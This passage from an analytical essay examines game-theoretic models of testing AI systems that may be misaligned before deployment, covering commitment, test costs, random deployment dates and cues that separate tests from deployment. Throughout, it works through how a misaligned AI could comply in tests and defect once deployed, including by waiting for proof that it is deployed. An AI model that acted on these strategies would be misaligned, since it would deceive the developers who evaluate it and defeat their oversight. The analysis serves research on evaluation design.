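In the example, γ is 1/5. The AI would comply 25% of the time if the developer refused every failure, so the developer must sometimes forgive one. Let p be the probability that it deploys an AI that has failed. The misaligned AI then gets

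[γ + (1 − γ)p](1 − 2γ),

where the first factor is its chance of deployment and the second is what deployment is worth to it. The slope of this payoff is zero at γ = 1/5 when p = 1/11. The developer therefore deploys every AI that passes and one in eleven that fail. It is willing to do this because an AI that complies 20% of the time is worth exactly nothing to it either way.

About 27% of misaligned AIs are deployed, since 20% pass the test and another 7% fail but are deployed anyway. The developer's average payoff is 2.0. It could approach 2.75 if the developer could commit to a rule, and would be 1.5 if it deployed without a test.

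The developer's ability to commit would not necessarily be good for anyone else. Without commitment, a misaligned AI is deployed and defects in about 22% of cases. At the limit of what commitment can achieve, the developer deploys every misaligned AI and half of them defect. The developer accepts this because a good deployment benefits it four times as much as a defection harms it. People who bore the harm without sharing the gain would prefer a developer that cannot commit.

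The formula for γ also means that misaligned AIs comply less often when the developer has more to gain. They comply 20% of the time at G = 4 and 1% of the time at G = 99. R does not appear in the formula because the AI's rate depends on the developer's payoffs, just as the company's rate in the trust game depended on the other player's payoffs.

R does affect how many tests the developer needs. With a clean record required, the AI's best rate must be at least 1/(G + 1), which happens when

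N ≥ (R + 1)/(RG − 1).

In the example, this is 2/3, so one test is enough. With G = 0.1 and R = 20, it is 21. If the smallest whole number of tests raises the AI's rate above 1/(G + 1), the developer lowers it again by sometimes forgiving a failure on the last test.

Chen and colleagues state that each player's payoff is the same in all equilibria in which the developer deploys after a clean record. This is true only if the AI chooses its best advance plan. If the developer requires two clean tests, there is also a multiselves equilibrium, the trap from the last section, in which the AI always defects because complying only once would not help it. The developer still earns 2.0, but the AI gets 0 instead of 0.16. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the AI would do better by complying a third of the time in every run.

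### How strong a promise the developer needs

Chen and colleagues consider the commitment required for disciplining fairly weak, because the developer only has to reject some AIs that would be worth using. The developer's temptation to break the commitment equals the value of such an AI, (G + 1)γ − 1. This is 0.25 for the rule with one test and close to 1.5 at the limit of 50% compliance.

Bounded commitment from the trust game also applies here. If the developer can forgo any gain up to x to keep its rule, misaligned AIs can comply at rates up to (1 + x)/(G + 1) before the developer breaks its rule. Each misaligned AI it deploys is then worth at most x, so the ceiling on its payoff rises from (1 − π)G to (1 − π)G + πx. In the example, a developer that can forgo a gain of 0.25 can enforce the rule with one test and earn 2.03. To earn close to 2.75, it must be able to refuse AIs worth almost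 1.5 each.

Concern for its reputation might partly hold a developer to a rule if it releases many AI systems. The game-theoretic model covers a single decision, so it cannot show how strong this effect would be.

### When the AI would rather comply than not be deployed

Chen and colleagues conclude that if L is positive, the developer can get full compliance from both types even without commitment. In the earlier example with R = 10 and L = 1, the developer would still require nine clean tests and earn G from every AI.

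This conclusion depends on a threat that the developer never has to carry out. The AI complies because it expects the developer to refuse to deploy it after a single failure. But if the developer believed that the AI complied in every run, it would treat a failed test as a slip. It would still expect the AI to comply in deployment, so it would want to deploy it. If the AI realised this, it would have no reason to comply.

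The multiselves agent equilibrium allows such threats because it constrains only the decisions that players reach, and in this equilibrium no AI ever fails. Lambert and colleagues discuss the same weakness in an extended version of their chase, in which the driver surrenders because the policeman threatens to cause a crash that would hurt them both. They define stricter versions of the concept that rule out such threats. If a version also required sensible behaviour after an accidental failure, the developer would deploy the AI despite the failure, and full compliance would unravel just as partial compliance does when L is −1.

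A real developer might well carry out the threat, since an unexpected failure could make it doubt everything it believed about the AI. An AI that expected this would comply. The result is therefore safest to apply to a developer that can at least commit to refusing an AI after its first failure.

### Adding a cost for each test

In Chen and colleagues' model, tests are free. When screening is best, one more test always has some chance of exposing a misaligned AI, so a developer that cannot commit to a rule will run every test available. If there were no maximum number of tests, the developer would keep testing forever and never deploy anything.

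Kovařík and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on strategic behaviour in testing, say that more realistic models should include, among other things, the cost of tests. The following extension, which is not in either paper, adds a cost of k per test to Chen and colleagues' game. The developer runs tests one at a time, pays k for each, and stops at the first failure.

Consider a developer that has seen N − 1 clean tests and would deploy the AI if it stopped now. Before any testing, the chance that the AI is misaligned, passes the first N − 1 tests and fails test N is πγ^(N−1)(1 − γ). Exposing such an AI saves the developer 1 − γ(G + 1), its average loss from deploying one. The developer reaches test N and pays for it with probability (1 − π) + πγ^(N−1), because aligned AIs always get that far. It therefore runs test N only if

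πγ^(N−1)(1 − γ)[1 − γ(G + 1)] ≥ k[(1 − π) + πγ^(N−1)].

As N grows, the left side shrinks towards zero while the right side never falls below k(1 − π). So for any positive cost, the developer stops after a finite number of tests.

In an example with π = 0.5, G = 0.5, R = 1 and k = 0.01, the developer loses 1% as much from a test as from a defection. If the AI expects four tests, it complies with probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.4. The developer then compares the following amounts.

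| Test | Expected saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1200 | 0.0100 |
| Second | 0.0480 | 0.0070 |
| Third | 0.0192 | 0.0058 |
| Fourth | 0.0077 | 0.0053 |
| Fifth | 0.0031 | 0.0051 |

The developer stops after the fourth test, as the AI expected. Four is the only number of tests for which the AI's expectation matches what the developer does. If the AI expected three tests, the developer would want a fourth, and if the AI expected five, the developer would skip the fifth. About 2.6% of misaligned AIs pass all four tests, and these AIs defect in 60% of runs.

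Cheaper tests let the developer get closer to perfect screening.

| Cost of a test | Tests after which the developer stops | Share of misaligned AIs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 0.001 | 7 | 0.3% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.04% |

Each tenfold fall in the cost of a test leads the developer to run only three more tests, but those three expose most of the remaining misaligned AIs. Screening in the original model is therefore perfect only because tests are free. In this example, screening falls only slightly short of perfect because an AI with R = 1 fails more than half its tests. An AI that barely minds complying would fail far fewer, and the developer would have to run many more tests to expose it.

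In this example, committing in advance to a number of clean tests would not help the developer much, because it would still choose to require four.

A testing cost has a different effect when disciplining is best. With G = 4 and R = 1, a misaligned AI that complies 20% of the time is worth nothing to the developer, so exposing it saves nothing. If the developer had to pay for the test, it would skip it, and the AI would then always defect. For the test to be worth its cost, the AI must comply slightly less than 20% of the time, and the developer must randomise between testing and not testing, as the user does in the trust game.

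When the cost of a test is k = 0.01, the AI complies 19.5% of the time. The developer tests 90% of AIs, refuses any that fail, and deploys the other 10% untested. Its average payoff is 1.99. As k approaches zero, the share of AIs that it deploys untested approaches 1/11, which is also the share of failing AIs that it deploys when tests are free.

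## Random deployment dates for an AI that remembers its tests

A developer cannot always make an AI forget its earlier runs. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can instead keep the AI uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random and keeping that number secret. An AI that remembers everything might then know that it is in its fourth run, but not whether that run is another test or the real task. The developer must still make the tests look like deployment, but no longer has to hide how many runs came before.

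If the developer can commit to deploying on a randomly drawn date, testing the AI until then works as well in the limit as testing an AI that forgets its tests. Chen and colleagues argue that drawing a random date is useless without this commitment, but they overlook equilibria in which the AI randomises.

### Drawing the number of tests from 0 to 9

Suppose the developer draws a whole number from 0 to 9, each with probability 1/10. It runs that many tests and deploys the AI if it complied in all of them, so deployment can fall on any of the first ten runs. Let π = 0.6, G = 1 and R = 1. Deploying without testing would have an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a developer that couldn't test would reject the AI and get 0.

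A misaligned AI has to choose the run in which it will first defect. If it waits until run t, there is a 1/10 chance that run t is real, which brings it R. There is also a (t − 1)/10 chance that an earlier run was real, in which case it complied and got −1. Its average payoff is

R/10 − (t − 1)/10.

Defecting in the first run is worth 0.1 to the AI, waiting until the second is worth 0, and waiting until the tenth is worth −0.8. The AI therefore defects in the first run, and the developer catches it in a test nine times in ten. The developer's average payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.34, compared with 0.4 if it knew the AI's type.

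The AI would defect at once whatever R is, because the chance of getting R is the same on every run and waiting only adds the risk of complying in deployment. A developer can therefore use this scheme without knowing R. But the share of misaligned AIs that escape falls slowly, from one in ten with ten possible dates to one in a hundred with a hundred dates. If AIs with R = 1 forgot their runs, only about 0.08% would pass nine tests.

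### Making later dates more likely

The developer can instead give the AI a reason to wait. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the first run, the second run and so on are real. If the AI puts off its first defection from run t to run t + 1, it gives up R and gets −1 whenever run t is real, but gains R whenever run t + 1 is real. Waiting is better when

qₜ₊₁ × R > qₜ × (R + 1).

Each date must therefore be more than (R + 1)/R times as likely as the one before. With R = 1, the probability must more than double each time, so with three possible dates the borderline probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

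| Run in which the AI first defects | Chance that it has already complied in deployment | Chance that it defects in deployment | AI's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Second | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Third | 3/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |

At these exact values, the AI is indifferent among the three plans. Moving a little probability from the earlier dates to the last one makes waiting strictly better. The AI then complies in the first two runs, whether or not they are real, and defects in the third. The developer deploys every misaligned AI, but 3/7 of them comply in deployment.

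As the developer adds dates, the share that complies rises towards R/(R + 1), the same ceiling as for a forgetful AI. The next table uses G = 4, R = 1 and π = 0.5, as in the example where a developer who can commit could approach 2.75 by testing a forgetful AI.

| Most tests the developer might run | Misaligned AIs that defect in deployment | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 |
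| 1 | 66.7% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 2.57 |
| 4 | 51.6% | 2.71 |
| 9 | 50.05% | just under 2.75 |

With a forgetful AI, the cutoff rule earned only 2.62 after 10,000 tests, because the cutoff had to allow for chance variation. An AI that remembers its runs can plan to comply in all the early ones, so the developer can demand a perfect record without rejecting the AIs it wants to use.

A developer unsure of R can still use a rising schedule. Suppose it uses ten dates, each twice as likely as the one before. If R is below 1, the AI defects in the first run, which is the real deployment in only 1 of 1,023 draws, so the developer catches nearly all misaligned AIs. If R is above 1, the AI waits for the last date and complies in about half of deployments. With G = 4, the developer does well in both cases. With G = 0.1, it needs 91% compliance to break even and would do badly in the second case, so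 the uniform draw would be safer.

### The temptation to ignore the draw

In the uniform scheme, the developer draws zero one time in ten and must deploy the AI untested. The developer still thinks the AI is 60% likely to be misaligned and knows that a misaligned AI will defect in the first run. The expected payoff is −0.2 for deploying immediately, 0 for refusing to deploy, and 0.4 for running one test first, because a misaligned AI would defect in the test and reveal itself. The developer therefore won't deploy the AI untested without a binding commitment.

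The AI can foresee this. If the first run is always a test, the AI complies in it and plans to defect in the second, which is now the first that could be a deployment. The developer is then tempted to make the second run a test as well.

The rising schedule gives the developer two reasons to deviate from it. A misaligned AI complies on every date but the last, so a developer that has drawn a late date would rather deploy at once and collect G from either type. If the developer waits for the last date, it knows that a misaligned AI will defect. With π = 0.6 and G = 1, the developer again expects −0.2 from deploying, so it refuses to deploy.

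Chen and colleagues consider this a much stronger commitment than rejecting a forgetful AI that would be worth using. The developer may have to release an AI that it believes is probably misaligned and, if so, certain to do harm.

### The case against testing without commitment

To support their conclusion that testing is useless without commitment, Chen and colleagues reason backwards from the last date on which deployment could happen.

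1. An AI that reaches the last date knows that the run is real, because it has counted the runs. If it is misaligned, it defects.
2. If both types have passed every test so far, the developer has learned nothing. With π = 0.6 and G = 1, it expects −0.2 from deploying and refuses.
3. The date before now becomes the last possible one. A misaligned AI knows this and defects there, so the developer refuses on that date too.
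4. The same reasoning removes every earlier date, and the developer never deploys.

A developer that starts out more optimistic may be willing to deploy on the last date. But according to this argument, it gets only the value of blind deployment, because misaligned AIs pass every test and then defect.

Having no last date does not stop the induction. The developer could, for example, toss a coin before each run and deploy the AI when the coin first lands heads. But the probabilities of all the dates must add up to 1, so they cannot keep rising by a factor of (R + 1)/R forever. At some point waiting stops being worthwhile for the AI, and there is a run by which every misaligned AI will have defected. If that run comes and the developer still loses nothing by testing, it would rather test than deploy. It therefore never deploys on that date, even if that date is drawn, and so does not keep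 to the schedule.

### What happens if the AI randomises

The backward induction assumes that a clean record never makes the developer more confident. This is true if misaligned AIs comply in every test, but if they sometimes defect in an early one, a clean record is evidence of alignment. When the number of tests is limited, there are equilibria in which misaligned AIs sometimes defect early, and the developer does better in them than by deploying without evidence from tests.

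The simplest case has one available test, with π = 0.6, G = 1 and R = 1 as before. Suppose the developer deploys the AI at once with probability 1/3, and otherwise tests it and deploys it if it complies.

- A misaligned AI that defects in its first run does harm when that run is real, which costs the developer 1/3 on average.
- One that complies in its first run and defects in its second brings the developer 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which also costs 1/3 on average.

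The developer loses at most 1/3 under either plan, so it earns at least 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 if aligned AIs always comply. In any equilibrium, the developer must earn at least as much as it would by switching to this plan, so it earns at least 0.2, whereas the induction would give it 0.

In equilibrium, the developer deploys at these rates and a misaligned AI complies in its first run with probability 1/3. Both of the AI's plans have an expected payoff of 1/3, so it is willing to randomise. The developer's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it deploys at once or tests first. A clean test lowers the chance of misalignment from 60% to 33%, so the developer is willing to deploy afterwards, even though a misaligned AI will then certainly defect.

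The developer does better with more tests. With nine available, it can double the probability of deployment from each date to the next. Its expected loss from a misaligned AI is then only 1/1,023, whichever run the AI chooses for its first defection. The developer's payoff is 0.3994, more than the 0.34 from committing to a uniform draw. Its equilibrium payoff approaches (1 − π)G as the number of tests grows, just as it does with a forgetful AI.

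This works only if the developer has a limited number of tests. A misaligned AI that has passed all nine will defect in the next run, so the developer would gain by making that run a tenth test. If the developer could add that test, the AI would expect it, and the equilibrium would disappear. A fixed launch date or a small stock of realistic tasks might set such a limit. The AI must believe that the developer cannot keep testing, but the developer does not have to promise to deploy when it would rather not.

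### Random and predictable inspections of people and firms

Economists have studied a similar choice for regulators, who can inspect a firm on fixed dates or at random. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that publishes what it finds about a firm whose income depends on its reputation. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to work hard, random inspections at a constant rate are the cheapest method, because a firm that knows the date can work hard just before it and relax afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to reveal much. When both aims matter, the best policy is to leave the firm alone for a set period after each inspection, after which the next inspection may come at random.

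Varas and colleagues assume that the inspector commits to its policy at the start. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, drop that assumption and find that the inspector gains nothing by randomising. If the inspector misses a scheduled inspection, the firm knows that the inspector has become lax, and the firm stops making an effort. The inspector keeps to the schedule to avoid this. With random dates, the firm cannot tell whether an inspection was skipped or none was due, so the inspector can save money by skipping some. An inspector that could commit to its policy would spend less by randomising.

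Fixed dates can work on a firm because neglect leaves lasting traces. For example, an inspector can still find a broken safety system a month later. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the cost of enforcing compliance with fixed dates grows without limit as these traces become shorter-lived. A test of an AI reveals only what it does in that run, which corresponds to the extreme case of no traces, so fixed dates would be useless against an AI that remembers its runs.

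In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a firm also pays the largest possible fine if an inspection shows that it lied about its compliance, whereas an AI that fails a test loses only the chance of deployment. Payments can have a similar effect to fines. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a customer who pays an AI provider according to the quality of its answers. The customer can check an answer cheaply and then decide whether to pay for a closer inspection. Random inspection can help the customer even if they cannot commit to how often they will inspect, and it never makes them worse off. But payments only influence someone who wants money, and the misaligned AI in Chen and colleagues' model cares only about what it does in deployment.

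Another difference is that the firm has to comply repeatedly. An inspector that skips a visit loses the firm's future effort, which makes the inspector's promise to visit believable. Chen and colleagues' game ends with a single deployment, so the developer has no future compliance to protect.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways for an inspector to commit to random dates. One body can plan the inspections and another carry them out, as in German banking supervision, where the central bank carries out audits that other authorities schedule. An inspector who oversees many firms can instead check a fixed share of them and publish the results. Neither solution is easy to apply to the random draw for an AI. An outside body could hold a developer to its testing plan, but it would sometimes have to order the release of an untested system that was probably misaligned.

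Field evidence suggests that unpredictable inspections work better when the inspected party can learn. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the Chilean fisheries service during a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited street markets on either predictable or unpredictable schedules, and researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish. Unpredictable visits greatly reduced illegal sales, but predictable ones were ineffective because vendors learned to hide the hake, or kept it on ice and said it had been caught in August. More frequent visits also backfired, because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner. In Chen and colleagues' model, the AI understands the testing scheme from the start, so it has nothing to learn. A real AI that remembered its tests might learn from each one, which would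 be a reason not to run as many as possible.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that sends a regulator twelve reports, of which the regulator audits four. If the company knows which four will be audited, it fills those in honestly and misstates the others, so the audits find nothing. When the regulator picks the four at random and keeps the choice private, some of the false figures fall in audited reports. Burnat and Davidson programmed the company to behave this way, so the simulation shows how the loophole works but not how often companies would use it.

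The economic results apply more directly to checks on AI companies than to tests of their systems, since a regulator can fine a company and inspect it again the next year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists unannounced random spot checks as one option for timing such reviews, along with fixed schedules and reviews after a significant change in risk.

### When the AI would rather comply than not be deployed

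An AI with a positive L has something to lose by failing a test, like a firm that wants to stay in business. With such an AI, having no last date does help.

Suppose that every run has the same chance, p, of being the real one. An AI that always complies is certain to reach deployment eventually, and gets L. If it defects in the present run, it gets R with probability p and otherwise fails a test and gets 0. It therefore complies whenever

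L > pR.

With R = 10 and L = 1, as in the earlier example, p must be below 10%. At exactly 10%, the developer would run an average of nine tests before deployment, the same number needed to make a forgetful AI with these payoffs always comply.

The AI complies on every date, so the developer gets G whenever it deploys and has no reason to change the date drawn. Chen and colleagues therefore say this result holds without commitment. But the developer is indifferent between testing first and deploying immediately. If testing reduced its payoff at all, the developer would skip the tests, and the AI would then defect in its first run. The AI must also believe that the developer would refuse to deploy it after a single failure, which is the same doubtful threat that supported full compliance by a forgetful AI.

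If there is a last possible deployment date, the AI defects on that date. If the developer committed to drawing the date uniformly from ten, the AI would comply on the first nine and defect on the tenth, or in one deployment out of ten. The developer can make this share as small as it likes by adding dates.

The table gives the highest payoff the developer can achieve, or get arbitrarily close to, when tests are free and it can run enough of them. The figures in brackets use π = 0.5, G = 4 and R = 1 in the middle column, and G = 4 in the last.

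| Developer and AI | AI would rather not be deployed than comply (L negative) | AI would rather comply (L positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can commit, AI forgets or remembers | (1 − π)G if R ≤ 1/G, otherwise (1 − π)G + π(RG − 1)/(R + 1) (2.75) | G (4) |
| No commitment, AI forgets | (1 − π)G (2) | G (4) |
| No commitment, AI remembers, tests run out | Blind deployment (1.5) according to Chen and colleagues, but (1 − π)G (2) if the AI randomises | The same as for negative L |
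| No commitment, AI remembers, tests never run out | No equilibrium in which the developer deploys | G (4) |

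## Clues that reveal a test or a deployment

The models of a forgetful AI have so far assumed that nothing in a run indicates whether it is a test. In practice, tests can differ from real tasks in formatting, in the tools available or in how much has already happened. Frontier models sometimes notice that they are being evaluated and behave differently, according to *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*.

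Chen and colleagues therefore let the AI see clues about whether it is being tested or deployed. The developer again commits in advance to deploying only after N clean tests, and the AI again forgets its earlier runs. Clues that are sometimes wrong slow screening down, often by a large factor, but do not stop it. Evidence that could only appear in deployment can stop it.

### When every clue can also appear in a test

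Suppose the AI sees one clue from a fixed list in each run. A misaligned AI can use the clue to comply more often in runs that look like tests. If the clues in different runs are related, it can also infer something about what it did earlier and will do later.

Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests still screen out almost every misaligned AI if every clue's chance of appearing in each test exceeds the same fixed probability ε, whatever happened before and however many tests there are. They call this condition full support in testing. Under it, no clue can make the AI certain, or nearly certain, that it is in deployment.

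The proof is short.

1. The AI chooses a separate compliance rate for each clue.
2. If all these rates were above the AI's ceiling, R/(R + 1), it would do better to fail the tests. So for at least one clue, its rate is R/(R + 1) or lower.
3. That clue appears in each test with a probability above ε, and the AI then defects with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1).
4. The AI therefore fails each test with a probability of at least ε/(R + 1), so its chance of passing all N is at most (1 − ε/(R + 1))^N, which approaches zero as N grows.

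Chen and colleagues finish with the law of large numbers instead of the explicit bound in step 4, but the bound shows how much a rare clue can weaken testing. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 0.6% of misaligned AIs pass a hundred tests. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows up to 95% to pass, and the developer would need about 9,200 tests to be sure of stopping 99%.

The theorem does not cover an AI that can count its runs. If the developer always runs 100 tests, the AI reaches a count of 101 only in deployment, so the condition fails.

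### What accurate clues cost the developer

In the simplest model for measuring how much clues slow screening, every run looks like either a test or a deployment. A test looks like a test with probability τ, and a deployment looks like a deployment with probability δ. Clues are independent across runs.

Suppose R = 1 and both accuracies are 90%. A test-like clue is then nine times as likely in any given test as in deployment. Complying when it appears greatly improves the AI's chance of passing and rarely costs it anything in deployment, so the AI always complies on test-like clues. It has a harder choice when a run looks like deployment, because one test in ten looks like that too. Its best compliance rate on those clues is

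γ_d = N/(N + 1) × [1 − 1/(δ(R + 1)) − τ/((1 − τ)N)],

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. With 100 tests, this is 100/101 × (0.444 − 0.09), or about 35%.

The AI now fails a test only if the test looks like deployment (a 10% chance) and the AI then defects (a 65% chance), so it fails each test with a probability of 6.5%. About 0.12% of misaligned AIs pass all hundred tests, whereas practically none would without clues. Those that pass defect in 58% of deployments, compared with 50.5% for an AI without clues.

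Substituting γ_d into the chance of passing gives

pass rate = (N/(N + 1))^N × [1 − (1 − τ)/(δ(R + 1))]^N,

as long as γ_d is positive. This is the pass rate for an AI without clues, except that R + 1 has become (R + 1) × δ/(1 − τ). Clues that are 90% accurate multiply R + 1 by nine, so an AI with R = 1 becomes as hard to screen out as an AI with R = 17 that sees no clues.

With few tests, γ_d is 0, and the AI defects whenever a run looks like deployment. It starts to comply on some of those clues only when

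N > τ/(1 − τ) × δ(R + 1)/(δ(R + 1) − 1).

In the example, this takes 21 tests. Chen and colleagues point out that this number grows in proportion to τ/(1 − τ). That ratio is 9 when clues in tests are 90% accurate and 99 when they are 99% accurate, and it grows without limit as τ approaches 1. The table shows the share of misaligned AIs with R = 1 that pass when τ and δ are equal.

| Accuracy of clues | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
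|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.04% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.12% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.23% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.25% |

Each time the clues become wrong a tenth as often, the developer needs about ten times as many tests. Almost all of this increase comes from τ, because raising δ from 50% to 100% only doubles the factor δ/(1 − τ), while the factor grows without limit as τ approaches 100%.

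An AI that strongly dislikes complying is easy to expose. If R is at most (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.11 when δ is 90%, the AI defects on every deployment-like clue and sometimes on test-like ones. If it always complied on test-like clues, it would comply in the 10% of deployments that look like tests, and its loss from doing so would outweigh everything it gains by defecting in the rest.

### Disciplining an AI that sees clues

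The robustness theorem is about screening. Chen and colleagues do not work out what happens when an AI that sees clues faces the cutoff rule, under which the developer deploys if the share of clean tests reaches a set level. With very many tests the calculation is simple, and it shows that disciplining still works but leaves little room for error.

If the clues in the earlier example (G = 4, R = 1) are 90% accurate, an AI that must keep a certain share of its tests clean will first comply whenever the clue points to a test, which makes 90% of its tests clean. If the cutoff is above 90%, it must also comply when the clue points to deployment.

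| Cutoff | Misaligned AI's compliance in deployment | Developer's payoff at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.75 |
| 91.1% | 20% (the developer's break-even rate) | 2.0 |
| Just under 94.4% | almost 50% (the AI's ceiling) | almost 2.75 |
| Above 94.4% | the AI fails | 2.0 |

Any cutoff between 20% and 50% would have made misaligned AIs worth using if they had no clues, but with clues the cutoff has to be between 91.1% and 94.4%. To find this range, the developer would have to know both R and how accurate the AI's clues are, and a small mistake about either could put the cutoff outside the range.

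For an AI with a positive L, which would rather comply than not be deployed, imperfect clues only raise the number of tests needed for full compliance. With R = 10 and L = 1, clues that are 90% accurate raise that number from nine to 81.

### When better clues help the developer

Chen and colleagues find that clues can help the developer. They set G = 1 and R above 1, so that a misaligned AI may comply often enough to be worth deploying, and keep the rule that requires a clean record. If the developer runs enough tests, its payoff rises as the AI recognises deployment more accurately.

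A more accurate deployment clue has two opposite effects on the AI. When the AI sees the clue, it is more likely to be in deployment, which gives it a reason to defect. But deployment is also worth more to the AI, because it is less likely to comply there by mistake, so it has a reason to protect its record. With many tests, the second effect is larger, and the AI complies more often when it sees a deployment clue.

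The gain is small. Suppose R = 3, π = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and the developer runs 100 tests. If δ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of misaligned AIs that pass rises from 0.5% to 2.2%. These AIs comply in about two thirds of deployments, so on average they benefit a developer with G = 1, whose payoff rises from 0.501 to 0.504. But the chance that a misaligned AI passes and then does harm also rises, from 0.16% to 0.74%.

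Chen and colleagues also state that more accurate clues in tests lower the developer's payoff in this setting. Their derivation includes the effect of τ on the AI's compliance rate but leaves out its direct effect on the chance of passing, which is the larger of the two when there are many tests. With δ at 0.9, increasing τ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the payoff slightly, from 0.5003 to 0.5036, again because more AIs that are worth using pass. A developer that wants to use such AIs would do far better with a cutoff rule than with more accurate clues of either kind.

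Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer might also give the AI information on purpose. For instance, the developer could tell the AI whether it has already defected, which would give an AI with a clean record more reason to keep that record clean.

### Evidence that could only appear in deployment

Suppose a deployed AI has probability q of finding conclusive evidence that it is deployed, and otherwise sees nothing informative. Assume for now that an AI being tested never sees anything informative.

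With proof that it is in deployment, a misaligned AI always defects. Without proof, it has to choose a compliance rate. Suppose it always complies unless it has proof. It then passes every test, and in deployment it gets R with probability q and −1 otherwise, for an average of

qR − (1 − q).

This is positive when q is above 1/(R + 1). Above that threshold, the AI can pass any number of tests with certainty and still expect to gain from deployment. Below it, the AI would lose more than it gained if it always complied without proof. It must therefore sometimes defect without proof, and because tests never contain proof, the developer can catch it defecting in one.

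The AI's exact compliance rate without proof is

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1) × 1/(1 − q),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table compares two values of q for R = 1, for which the threshold is 50%. "Harm" is the chance that a misaligned AI passes and then defects.

| Tests | Pass rate, q = 0.4 | Harm, q = 0.4 | Pass rate, q = 0.6 | Harm, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 31% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
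| 2 | 31% | 21% | 69% | 46.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 6% | 3% | 100% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 100% | 60% |

At q = 0.4, more tests keep exposing misaligned AIs, but at q = 0.6, a misaligned AI that faces four or more tests complies in all of them and then defects in 60% of deployments. Adding tests would neither change this nor reveal the problem to the developer, because the AI would pass every one.

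In this case, running more tests can increase the harm. The chance that a misaligned AI passes and then defects is 46% with two tests and 60% with four. With two tests, the AI risks defecting without proof that it has been deployed, so the tests sometimes catch it. Four tests make exposure likely enough that it prefers to wait for proof.

Testing may still be worthwhile above the threshold, because an AI that never expected a test would always defect. With G = 1 and an even chance of misalignment, the developer's payoff at q = 0.6 is 0.4 with four tests and 0 with none. But if G = 0.1, four tests help very little. The developer should deploy only if the prior probability of misalignment is below 9% with no tests, 19% with two tests, or 15% with four.

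Kovařík and colleagues explain the result by noting that an AI that expects to find proof in most deployments can treat its absence as a sign that it is probably in a test. At q = 0.6 with four tests, an AI that counts its runs and always complies when it lacks proof would put the chance that it is in a test at 4/4.4, or 91%, when it finds none. With no clues at all, it would put the chance at 80%.

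### How low the threshold can be

An AI that gains more by defecting, or loses less by complying, can wait for rarer evidence. The threshold is 50% for R = 1, 10% for R = 9 and 1% for R = 99. If the AI loses nothing by complying (L = 0), the threshold is zero, so any positive q eventually makes further tests useless.

The coding assistant was an AI of this last kind. Without clues, 37% of misaligned assistants passed 1,000 tests, and each of those then wrote about ten pieces of vulnerable code in 10,000 uses. Suppose one real use in a thousand contains proof that it is real. The assistant then passes for certain, because it complies in all 1,000 tests, and still writes about ten pieces of vulnerable code. Running 10,000 tests would reduce that number to about one for an assistant without clues, but would not reduce it for an assistant that sees proof.

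The most favourable result in the earlier models was that an AI with a positive L can be made to comply every time. This no longer holds if the AI can get proof that it is in deployment, because it will defect whenever it has that proof. With R = 10, L = 1, G = 4 and q = 0.1, the developer would earn at most 3.5 from each misaligned AI instead of 4, however many tests it ran.

### Recognisable tests do less damage than recognisable deployments

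A test can also contain proof that it is a test. Let p be the probability that the AI finds such proof in a given test. If it does, it complies, so the developer learns nothing from that run but can still learn from runs in which the AI finds no proof.

For example, suppose R = 1, q = 0 and the AI recognises 90% of tests. Seeing no proof is then the best sign of deployment the AI can get. With up to 18 tests, it always defects when it sees no proof. With 100 tests, it complies in 41% of such runs, and only 0.2% of misaligned AIs pass. If the developer instead ran ten tests that the AI could not recognise, 0.04% would pass. The 100 tests do somewhat worse because chance sometimes leaves the developer with fewer than ten useful ones.

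A developer can therefore make up for recognisable tests by running more of them, as long as some remain convincing, but running more tests cannot make up for recognisable deployments once q is above the threshold. Counting how often an AI correctly identifies tests would not show this difference. An AI that recognised nine tests in ten but no deployments would be much easier to screen than one that recognised no tests but 60% of deployments.

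This does not contradict the robustness theorem, which requires every clue that appears in deployment to have some chance of appearing in a test. Proof of deployment can never appear in a test. The theorem's condition is also stricter than necessary, since screening works for q = 0.4, where the condition also fails.

If the developer can reproduce the AI's "proof", they can restore the condition by putting it into a few tests. With R = 1 and q = 0.6, testing exposed no more misaligned AIs after the first few tests. If one test in a hundred contained the same evidence, the AI would still defect whenever it saw that evidence, because most deployments would contain it. About 37% of misaligned AIs would then pass 100 tests, and 0.7% would pass 500. The developer could also limit the inputs that the AI receives in deployment to ones that match the tests, as Kovařík and colleagues suggest.

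Neither remedy works for evidence the developer does not know about. The developer would see the same perfect records whether the AI was aligned or waiting for something no test contained.

### A limit that holds whatever the AI wants

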